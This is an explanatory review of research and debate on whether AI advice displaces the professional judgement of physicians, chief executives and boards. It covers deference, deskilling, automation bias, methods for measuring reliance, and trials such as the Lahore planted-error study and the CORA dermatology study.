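# Does AI displace the judgement of chief executives, boards and physicians?

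## What displacement of judgement means and how it is measured

Professional judgement is a decision that a qualified person makes by weighing the details of a case and is accountable for. A physician exercises it when choosing a treatment for a patient whose symptoms fit two diseases, a chief executive when deciding whether to buy a competitor, and a board of directors when approving or rejecting the purchase. All three take advice. Physicians consult colleagues and guidelines, and boards hire lawyers and bankers. In recent years many have also begun to consult artificial intelligence (AI), often a large language model (LLM), which is a system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language, as ChatGPT does.

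AI displaces a professional's judgement when its output settles a decision that the professional would otherwise have settled by weighing the case. A laboratory analyser produces a number for the physician to interpret, but AI systems often produce the interpretation itself, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning. Researchers have studied physicians in a fair number of experiments. There is much less evidence on chief executives and boards, mostly surveys and a few documented cases.

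Written standards expect chief executives, boards and physicians to decide for themselves. For physicians, the main one is the *Declaration of Seoul on Professional Autonomy and Clinical Independence* (2008) by the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations. It describes a freedom to exercise professional judgement without undue influence from outsiders, because medicine is complex, physicians train for years in weighing evidence, and patients expect recommendations based on clinical grounds. This freedom is limited by the evidence base, among other things, so a physician who ignores good evidence cannot use independence as a defence. The WMA's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) applies the principle to AI. Physicians must continue to exercise their judgement, should be able to override an AI recommendation, and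 keep final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy.

Section 173 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* likewise requires directors, including a chief executive with a seat on the board, to "exercise independent judgment". Patients and shareholders both need someone who has looked at the case and whom they can hold to account.

### Four senses of displacement

The word covers four situations, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

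Deference means following advice that one would have rejected on reflection. For example, a physician suspects a blood clot in the lung, reads an AI answer that favours pneumonia, and prescribes antibiotics without reconsidering the swollen calf she noted earlier. A chief executive doubts a supplier's finances but signs the contract because an AI summary rates the risk as low, though half an hour reading the accounts would have revived those doubts.

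Deskilling is a decline in how well a professional performs without AI. For example, a radiologist who has read scans with AI markings for three years might miss a small tumour she would once have caught when the software is down. A director who has long relied on an LLM to find the weak points in management's forecasts might no longer be able to find them in a meeting without it.

Sometimes people still form their own judgement, but an organisation overrules it. A hospital physician may think a patient needs another week on the ward but send the patient home because the hospital's software predicted discharge on day five and managers circulate a monthly list of doctors who exceed the prediction. A chief executive may close a plant he would have kept because the company's largest investor told him to close whichever plants an AI system ranks lowest. Pressure to comply is older than AI, and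 the WMA names governments, administrators and insurers as possible sources of interference with clinical decisions. In its AI statement, the WMA adds that nobody should use the data that AI systems collect about clinicians to penalise them.

Handover is the formal transfer of a decision to an AI system. A clinic might let software read photographs of patients' eyes and refer or clear the patients with no doctor looking. A board might resolve that an AI system will approve customer credit up to a set limit without an executive's signature. Handover doesn't require anyone to be careless or under pressure, and it may itself be an act of good judgement. Sánchez describes a trial of one such system in 900 people with diabetes, in which software screened for eye disease without a specialist's reading.

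An hour-long experiment can detect deference. Deskilling takes months to appear, and detecting it requires testing people without AI. Evidence of pressure and handover comes mostly from policies, contracts and court files. So an experiment in which physicians resist bad AI advice does not show what they do when an insurer or employer wants them to follow it.

An AI's answer can change someone's mind without displacing their judgement in any of these senses. A physician might read the answer, notice that it accounts for a blood result she had overlooked, check the result and revise her diagnosis. The AI's output prompted the revision, but she weighed the evidence and made the decision herself. *Oscars 2026*, a note on directors' duties by the law firm RPC, describes a similar standard for company directors, who may rely on advice provided they use their own judgement in deciding whether to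 follow it.

An observer sees the same thing in both cases, one diagnosis and then another. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines reliance as behaviour, which an observer can record, and separates it from trust, which is an attitude. A client may distrust a bank's adviser and still take the advice as the best option available. Asking professionals whether they trust an AI system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they defer to it. Researchers instead look at what people do over many cases, some with correct advice and some with incorrect advice.

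### The answer-advice-answer experiment

The standard method comes from psychology and is called the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers again, keeping or changing the first answer. Schemmer and colleagues argue that without the first answer, researchers cannot tell how the person would have decided without the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes how researchers can also use the first answer to calculate the best result obtainable by combining the person's information with the AI's, and then compare actual decisions with that benchmark. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used a design with at least these two answering steps.

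In an invented example of the scoring, a physician reads 40 written cases and decides whether to admit each patient to hospital. Specialists have agreed on the right answers beforehand.

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Number of cases | Her final answer is right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 23 | 23 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 |

Uptake of right advice is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when the person is wrong and the AI is right. She switched in 6 of the 9 such cases, or 67%. Resistance to wrong advice is how often a person keeps their own answer when the person is right and the AI is wrong. She kept hers in 4 of the 5 such cases, or 80%. Schemmer and colleagues, who introduced the two measures, call them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The remaining 26 cases count towards neither measure because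 she and the AI agreed from the start.

Agreement with the AI does not prove deference to it. The physician's final answer matches the AI's in 33 of the 40 cases, but she had reached 26 of those answers before seeing any advice. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement. It also reports a "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. For this physician it is 7 out of 14, which counts six good switches and one bad one alike.

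The accuracy of final decisions is no better a guide. She finishes with 33 right answers. A colleague who gives the same first answers but then adopts all of the AI's finishes with 32, the AI's own score. Their accuracy differs by only one case, but she resists 80% of the wrong advice and the colleague resists none. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, and they caution that this measure cannot show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

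In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, before and after seeing an LLM's answer. Uptake of right advice was 64.3% and resistance to wrong advice was 64.6%. The resistance figure is based on only 48 of the 736 decisions, those in which the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. As AI improves and makes fewer mistakes, studies have fewer chances to observe how people handle them, unless researchers introduce some deliberately.

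Neither uptake nor resistance means much without the other. A person who switches in a fixed share of disagreements, whether or not the advice is right, scores that share on uptake and the remainder on resistance, so the two add up to 100%. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement, for example, will score about 50% on both. Only a sum above 100% indicates an ability to tell right advice from wrong, and the dermatology figures add up to 129%.

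Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures in an experiment where about 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw the AI's answer without an explanation scored 30% on uptake and 72% on resistance. The two scores add up to barely more than 100%, which suggests that these participants mostly kept their first answer whether or not the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the high resistance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. Among participants who also saw highlighted words as an explanation, uptake was higher, at 39%, and resistance was almost the same, so that group did distinguish slightly between right and wrong advice.

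Many business decisions depend on a quantity, and for these researchers use weight of advice: (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer). A chief executive forecasts sales of £200 million, sees an AI forecast of £240 million and settles on £210 million. The weight of advice is (210 − 200) ÷ (240 − 200) = 0.25, so he moved a quarter of the way to the AI's forecast. Zero would mean that he ignored the advice, and 1 that he adopted it outright. If the AI had also forecast £200 million, the formula would divide by zero, so agreement is uninformative here too.

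An average weight of advice can hide differences in how people respond. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a choice among the three responses in its title. An average of 0.25 across four executives may mean that each moved a quarter of the way towards the forecast, or that one adopted it whole and three ignored it. Only the second case is a concern, because one executive gave up their own estimate entirely. The measure also does not account for the quality of the advice.

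Measuring uptake and resistance requires a known correct answer, which is a serious problem for research on executives and boards. A written medical case can have a known correct answer, but when a company decides against an acquisition, there is no outcome to compare the decision with.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so that its errors become the user's errors. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". Automation bias covers errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because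 the system failed to flag it. The EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of this tendency.

Errors of omission are harder to study. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, argues that clinicians take the absence of an alert as active reassurance, regardless of what they know about the system's miss rate. The answer-advice-answer design may well understate this effect, because participants have already searched the case alone before a missing alert could reassure them.

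Commission errors are easier to detect. Chanda and colleagues expect automation bias to produce high uptake and almost no resistance, but their physicians as a group did not show this pattern. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be the ordinary way people take advice when they are uncertain.

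The opposite error is to discount good advice. Participants in the hotel-review experiment were right only 55.5% of the time on their own, yet they rejected the AI's correct answer in about 70% of the cases where it would have helped. They had some reason to be wary, because the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. People also discount advice on numerical estimates. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually reduces error, so a sensible weight of advice would be near 0.5. Himmelstein and Budescu give 0.2 to 0.3 as the common range, and other pooled estimates are nearer 0.4. A physician who never changes her answer scores 100% on resistance and keeps her judgement entirely her own, but she misses every illness that only the AI identified.

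### What written cases leave out

Much of the evidence on physicians comes from vignette studies, in which professionals decide written cases rather than real ones. This format lets researchers fix the right answer in advance and show every participant the same wrong advice. It also leaves out much of what judgement involves in practice, because someone has already selected the relevant facts, there is no patient to re-examine, and a mistake harms nobody.

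Planting errors in an experiment also distorts its results. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists saw what they believed were an AI product's suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have. Sánchez accepts the result as proof that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not as an estimate of how often it misleads them in routine screening. Such an estimate could be too high or too low, because people may check less when nothing is at stake, or more when they know that researchers are studying their decisions.

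The experimental sequence has weaknesses too. A person who answers twice considers the case twice, and some would have corrected themselves without advice. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the LLM's effect from that of reconsideration alone. A comparison group that answered twice without AI would have helped. Committing to a first answer may also make people less likely to defer to the AI, and a busy physician who opens the tool before forming a view lacks that protection.

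In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or online crowd workers, and seven studies used simulated AI. Researchers have thus developed the measures mainly on people with no professional judgement to displace, which makes the smaller number of experiments on practising physicians especially valuable. Chief executives and directors are even harder to recruit, and their decisions are difficult to condense into a short written scenario because groups argue over them for weeks with incomplete information.

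## Four views of what AI does to professional judgement

Physicians, directors and researchers disagree about how much AI displaces judgement and whether the displacement matters. Most hold one of four views or a mixture of them. Some think AI is eroding judgement because people stop checking its answers and stop practising their own skills. Others think AI only provides advice and the professional remains in charge. Others argue that people should defer to AI wherever its judgements are better than theirs. And some think organisations displace more judgement than AI does, through targets, workloads and liability rules that determine a decision before anyone considers the case.

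### Judgement is eroding

An LLM's wrong answers usually read as well as its right ones. Graham McMahon, who heads the council that accredits continuing education for US doctors (ACCME), warned in May 2026 that this fluency can produce an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling that one understands something better than one does. ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026) summarises his essay, which also names automation bias as a danger. A physician who reads a clear explanation of why her patient has pneumonia may feel that she has worked through the case herself, and not go back to the X-ray. The lawyer Sean Domnick has the same habit in mind when he argues, in *Can independent medical judgment survive AI in medicine?* (2026), that the real risk to physicians is losing their independent judgement, not their jobs.

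People who stop checking AI's answers also lose practice at making the judgements themselves. Fares Alahdab, who teaches health informatics at the University of Missouri, describes "a downside that creeps in over time, very silently" in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the association of US medical colleges (AAMC). *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey does not show that anyone has lost a skill. The best-known evidence of actual loss comes from studies of colonoscopy. Yuichi Mori, who co-authored one of them, told Lenharo that nobody has an established remedy for deskilling.

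Trainees face a different problem, because they have no skill to lose yet. Nguyen (2026), in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, describes a trainee who meets a patient with confusing symptoms and asks an AI tool for the likely diagnoses before listing any of her own. Even if the AI's list is correct, she misses practice at making one, which is a hard skill she is supposed to be learning. For example, only 5.1% of more than 42 million US emergency visits for chest pain ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, so a doctor has to consider many other explanations. A trainee who always starts from the AI's list learns to edit diagnoses without learning to produce them. Nguyen calls the result never-skilling and compares it to learning to drive with the autopilot always on.

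Never-skilling would also undermine the usual safeguard of having a human check the machine. A doctor who has never learned to construct a diagnosis would struggle to notice that the AI has left one out. The geriatrician Rachael Bedard writes in *AI made me a better doctor. It's made medicine students worse* that AI makes her a better doctor, but she worries about its effect on the students and residents she teaches.

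Some doctors reply that medicine has always shed skills. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, once feared for young surgeons who trained on keyhole and robotic operations and did not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the instruments can deal with many of those complications, and surgeons rarely need to open the abdomen (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the AAMC that he can no longer read a map "and that's fine". Others compare AI to the pocket calculator, which did not ruin children's mathematics as people had feared. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) questions the comparison, because a calculator only does sums, while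 current AI systems also perform tasks that involve interpretation and judgement. In Chehade's example, surgeons could safely lose the old skill only once they no longer needed it as a backup for the new tools.

In business, the worry is about boards as groups. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Mark Freebairn, who leads board recruitment at the search firm Odgers, says AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand. Companies appoint several directors partly so that one will spot what another misses. If they all prepare from the same AI summary, they may all overlook the same liability. On lost skills, the closest business evidence in Lenharo's article concerns accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. When the company removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, but routine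 bookkeeping is quite different from judging an acquisition.

### AI advises and the professional decides

Medical associations mostly treat AI as one more source of advice. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI's role is to assist. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies that AI should be an assistive tool and never an autonomous decision-maker, according to the AMA. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, wants AI to "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decisions, according to a position statement quoted in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026).

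They mainly argue that judgement involves more than getting the answer right. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. Under an AMA framework from August 2026, physicians are responsible for balancing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. For example, an AI system might correctly estimate that chemotherapy will give an 84-year-old woman four more months, but she may still prefer to spend her remaining time at home. Somebody has to find that out and help her decide.

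Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive-care physician in Boston, gave an example of how this can work in WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025). A patient on a ventilator tested positive for streptococcal pneumonia, and the team wanted to switch to a narrow antibiotic targeting that bacterium. Abdulnour remembered that the patient had also tested positive a few months earlier. He wondered whether the test was picking up the old infection, and asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature. Its answer, which cited sources, was that a false positive was possible. He read "every word", checked the references and kept the patient on broad antibiotics. The patient improved, and later tests showed the decision was right.

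The AI changed the team's plan here without displacing anyone's judgement. But the doubt came from Abdulnour, the most senior physician on the unit, who knew the patient and took the time to check. A tired junior doctor with the same tool might not have asked the question.

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, in which 99% said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. These answers show what physicians think should happen. A doctor with final authority can still approve every recommendation unread, so the associations' position depends on how doctors use that authority.

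Some people in business hold a similar view. Birchall says AI's role in boardrooms is shifting from notetaker to "sparring partner". One chief executive has an AI system play an activist investor, and a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks AI to argue against every deal. Used this way, AI raises objections that the board still has to answer. Pippa Begg, who runs the software company Board Intelligence, expects AI to interrupt meetings one day to disagree, but she calls giving it a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

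These accounts come largely from people who sell AI to boards. Both users are anonymous, and both accounts come from Brian Stafford, the head of the board-software company Diligent. Stafford also sees it as an advantage that AI spares directors the awkwardness of playing devil's advocate. Someone worried that AI erodes judgement would see that as a drawback, since directors who never have to oppose a colleague's deal get no practice at it.

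### Where the machine judges better, defer to it

The argument for deference is older than AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether experts or formulas are better at predicting what people will do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how experts and formulas are compared. Both receive the same data about a person and predict which of a few possible outcomes will occur, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. The expert weighs the data informally, the formula combines them by a fixed rule, and then someone counts how often each was right.

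According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the sociologist Ernest Burgess made the earliest comparison of expert and mechanical prediction in 1928. For each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades from test scores, personal details and an interview. A formula that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades matched the counsellors for female students and beat them for male students.

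Meehl found about 20 comparisons of experts with formulas, and the experts did not clearly win any of them. Grove later collected 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to corporate bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a gap such as 60% right against 50%. In most of these studies the experts had information that the formula lacked, and their experience made little or no difference.

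Recht argues that the experts lose almost by definition. Suppose 100 law-school applicants have identical files and 70 of them would pass the course. A rule that predicts a pass for everyone is right 70 times. An admissions officer who has only the files cannot tell the applicants apart. If she predicts that 20 of them will fail, she will on average be right about 6 of those 20 and 56 of the other 80, or 62 in all. More generally, let q be the share of people with identical data who pass, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the scores for predicting p about someone who passes or fails. The group's average score is q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0). The best prediction therefore depends only on q and the scoring method, and the obvious way to estimate q is to count past cases.

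An expert can still outperform a formula that is out of date. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades although they stop working well within years. An expert can also outperform the formula by knowing something that is not in the data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but proposed counting how often they are right when they claim an exception and ignoring them if they do worse than the formula. He and his colleagues Dawes and Faust later concluded that clinicians left to themselves "identify too many 'exceptions'", in a passage quoted by CogSci Summaries, an online collection of research summaries.

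The modern case against overrides starts from the fact that, when there are only two options, overriding a machine raises accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose an AI system is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a physician overrides it in ten. Even if she catches its single mistake, she turns nine right answers into wrong ones. She has to be more selective as the AI improves. But this calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the mistake she catches is a missed heart attack and her nine errors are unnecessary nights in hospital, the overrides may well be justified.

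Opponents of statistical prediction have long objected that people are not statistics. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, since his own life determines what he will do. Grove and Meehl answer that no patient who asks how often an operation succeeds would accept being told that she is unique and percentages are therefore irrelevant. They also object to professionals who say they use both formulas and their own judgement. If a formula predicts that Jones will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. Anyone who describes AI as an adviser likewise needs a policy for cases where the AI and the professional disagree.

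The philosophers Bishop and Trout take the argument furthest, writing that experts would sometimes do better to hand their cases to a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out, and then follow the result. Meehl himself still thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions. Clinicians may also have to supply the data, for example by rating how withdrawn a patient seems. *Man vs Model of Man*, an early follow-up to Meehl's work, gives the human the role of a scientist who finds new cues and builds better prediction systems.

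The best-known current defenders of this view are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and colleagues, 2026), they reject Wachter's prediction that physicians with AI will provide the best care and AI alone an "economy class". They argue that AI already equals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, they say, adding a physician to correct it tends to make the results worse. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. They also point to chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had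 overtaken the best teams of humans and programs.

Emanuel argues in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), that as AI improves, a doctor who overrides it becomes more likely to introduce an error than to find one. He and his co-authors cite deskilling as a reason to expect AI's lead to grow, while people who fear the erosion of judgement conclude from the same decline that doctors should use AI less or later. Emanuel also accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down, which raises the question of how those doctors would stay in practice.

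Meehl compared people with fixed rules on narrow, repeated predictions. An LLM also answers the open-ended questions he left to experts, so the case for deferring to it also needs evidence about LLMs. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence on LLMs comes from simulated cases, and the cardiologist Eric Topol therefore calls their conclusion unproven. Sumant Ranji, another physician, writes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that hospitals working to quality targets have often improved a measurable step in care without making patients healthier, and that a better score for diagnosis or following guidelines could be another such step. Two of the four authors also have money at stake. Medical Economics notes that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI-based care company, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

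Few people in business go that far. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers board meetings, told Birchall that AI "removes emotion, stress, and bias" and can point out when a director is ignoring the facts. She adds that the law cannot hold a bot responsible. Freebairn doubts that AI is impartial and asks how a director could test whether an algorithm is right. Meehl's test was to count successes. A lender can do this after approving thousands of loans, but a board that buys three companies in ten years has too few cases to test either its own judgement or the AI's.

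### Organisations displace judgement

A professional can weigh a case well, disagree with the AI and still not get to decide. Few writers have developed this into a full theory, but several describe parts of it. Recht comes closest. He argues that bureaucracies reduce people to data in order to make decisions about them, and that technology companies profit from helping. The resulting systems take discretion away from people such as family doctors and trial judges, who often consider benefits that an average does not capture.

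Changes in how doctors are employed have made this easier in medicine. Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi write in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* that US physicians in the 2000s could largely choose which new technologies suited their practice. Most no longer own their practices. When a health system buys an AI tool and builds it into the patient record, a doctor who dislikes it may have to work with it anyway.

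Workload can have the same effect without any order to comply. A clinic that gives a doctor 15 minutes per patient might cut that to 8 after buying an AI system that drafts treatment plans. She may be able to spot a bad plan but have no time to look for one. Alahdab says that doctors' shortage of time makes reliance on AI a slippery slope.

Liability rules mostly still assume that a physician has exercised independent judgement, as EMARKETER notes, and payment rules assume that a clinician has delivered the care. A hospital therefore has reason to keep a doctor's signature on a decision even if software effectively made it. The doctor is then responsible for a decision she had little chance to judge for herself. Insurers also put pressure on physicians' judgement, and the AMA opposes their use of AI instead of a physician's review to decide what to cover.

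The evidence from boardrooms is little more than anecdote. Stafford told one chief executive about an AI product for boards, and the man said he would happily replace a couple of his directors with it. He asked whether it could cost half of what he paid them, and explained, "I want to make them nervous." Birchall reports that he was half joking. Still, directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, and a director who fears replacement may hesitate to oppose a plan that the chief executive favours and the software recommends.

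Organisational pressure can also discourage the use of AI. A hospital afraid of lawsuits may tell its doctors to ignore an AI system that is usually right, and Emanuel and colleagues regard liability and payment rules as obstacles to AI care that could help patients. The psychology of advice still matters, because managers can also be too impressed by a fluent answer. But if organisations are the main cause, teaching doctors to be more sceptical will do little, and the remedies lie in staffing, contracts and law.

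### The questions that divide them

The four views overlap. Nguyen, for instance, fears that AI will erode judgement but wants doctors to keep using it, provided they think first. The views differ on a few questions, most of which evidence can help to answer.

- What happens when the AI is wrong? If physicians usually hold on to a right answer against wrong advice, AI can safely serve as an adviser. If they often give it up, then keeping a human in charge protects patients less than the medical associations suppose.
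- Does the professional add anything when the AI is right? Emanuel and colleagues expect overrides to do more harm than good. They would be mistaken if doctors regularly know about broken legs, such as a symptom the patient mentioned only in person.
- Does skill survive? Experienced doctors may lose it and trainees may never gain it, and these are separate risks. How much either matters depends on how often people will have to work without AI or correct it.
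- Does live practice resemble the experiments? A physician who resists bad advice in a written case might accept it in a crowded clinic, or the reverse.
- Do executives and boards resemble physicians? If not, findings about a doctor reading a scan may not apply to them.
- Do safeguards work? The psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus advises doctors to "do the work first, consult AI second". The rule is cheap and sensible, but someone has to show that busy people follow it and that it improves their decisions.

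## Do physicians follow AI advice when it is wrong?

Physicians follow wrong AI advice fairly often, although in most experiments they also reject much of it. How often they follow it depends largely on their experience and on how the AI presents its answer. Some researchers plant errors in the advice, while others study errors the AI makes on its own.

### Planted errors in Lahore

In Pakistan, between June and August 2025, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran the best-known randomised trial with planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. If training in AI protects physicians from bad advice, it should have protected these participants.

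Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could read a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), use conventional medical resources, or do neither. Half of the physicians were offered error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

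Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. On the leading diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1% respectively.

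Physicians were randomly assigned to receive the errors, so the errors are the most likely cause of the gap. The trial also shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the cases in the planted-error group contained none. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, a rough estimate is that physicians still got the leading diagnosis right in most of the flawed ones, about 62% (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). If the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT were unaffected, the whole drop of 29 points came from the 70% who did, and their accuracy fell by about 41 points, to roughly half.

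The trial cannot show how much harm bad advice does in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose both the errors and how many to plant. An AI system that was wrong in one case in 20, and misled physicians as badly as the planted errors did, would lower their overall accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points (0.05 × 29). Its correct advice in the other 19 cases could easily make up for that. But an AI's natural mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, because they tend to occur in cases that confuse everyone. Physicians who see several errors in one sitting may also become more suspicious than those who see one a month.

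### Mistakes the AI made by itself

Chanda and colleagues, whose dermatology study supplied the uptake and resistance figures given earlier, did not plant any errors in the AI's advice. The team, based mainly at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, built an assistant called CORA. For each question, it searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, and an LLM used them to write an answer. The study's 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after completing specialist training.

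Physicians answered a multiple-choice question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one of the 46 did worse with it. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, almost five corrections for every right answer abandoned. The ratio was less favourable in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, where trainee doctors read children's X-rays with and without AI. With AI, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and gave up a right one in 1.5%.

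In the CORA study, physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA's advice was wrong in 17 of those cases, but in the other six it matched the physician's original answer, so bad advice does not explain those changes. People who answer a question twice sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one even without AI advice.

The physicians' resistance to wrong advice varied enormously with the cited passages.

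| How the physician judged the passages | Switched when CORA was right and she was wrong | Kept her answer when CORA was wrong and she was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own right answer when nothing seemed to support the AI's wrong one, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support the AI. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to notice when a passage about the right disease and drug lacked the fact needed to settle the question. Developers add citations so that users can check answers, but in these cases physicians looked at the citations and became more convinced of a wrong answer.

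Paying attention to the citations was still sensible, although they sometimes misled physicians. In disagreements where either CORA or the physician was right, CORA was right 84% of the time (121 of 144) when a passage seemed to support its answer, and 67% of the time (50 of 75) when none did. A physician who switched to CORA's answer whenever she saw apparent support would have gained about five right answers for each one she lost. When physicians saw no support, their caution led them to keep a wrong answer in 33 of the 50 cases where CORA was right.

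The 35% figure comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also observed how physicians judged the passages rather than assigning good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone already convinced by the answer may have rated them generously. Her rating would then be a result of changing her mind, not the cause. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to settle this, in which physicians would see right and wrong answers with supporting passages, passages merely on the same topic, or no passages.

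The procedure differed from ordinary use in two ways that could have affected the result. The physicians had to judge every passage before giving a final answer, which is more checking than a doctor between patients is likely to do. The researchers also removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook. A doctor who sees a familiar title under a wrong answer might trust it more than these physicians trusted an anonymous extract.

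### Experienced physicians resist better

Earlier evidence from radiology looked much worse. In the mammography experiment described above, published as *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. According to Sánchez, the accuracy of even the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was right to 45.5% when it was wrong.

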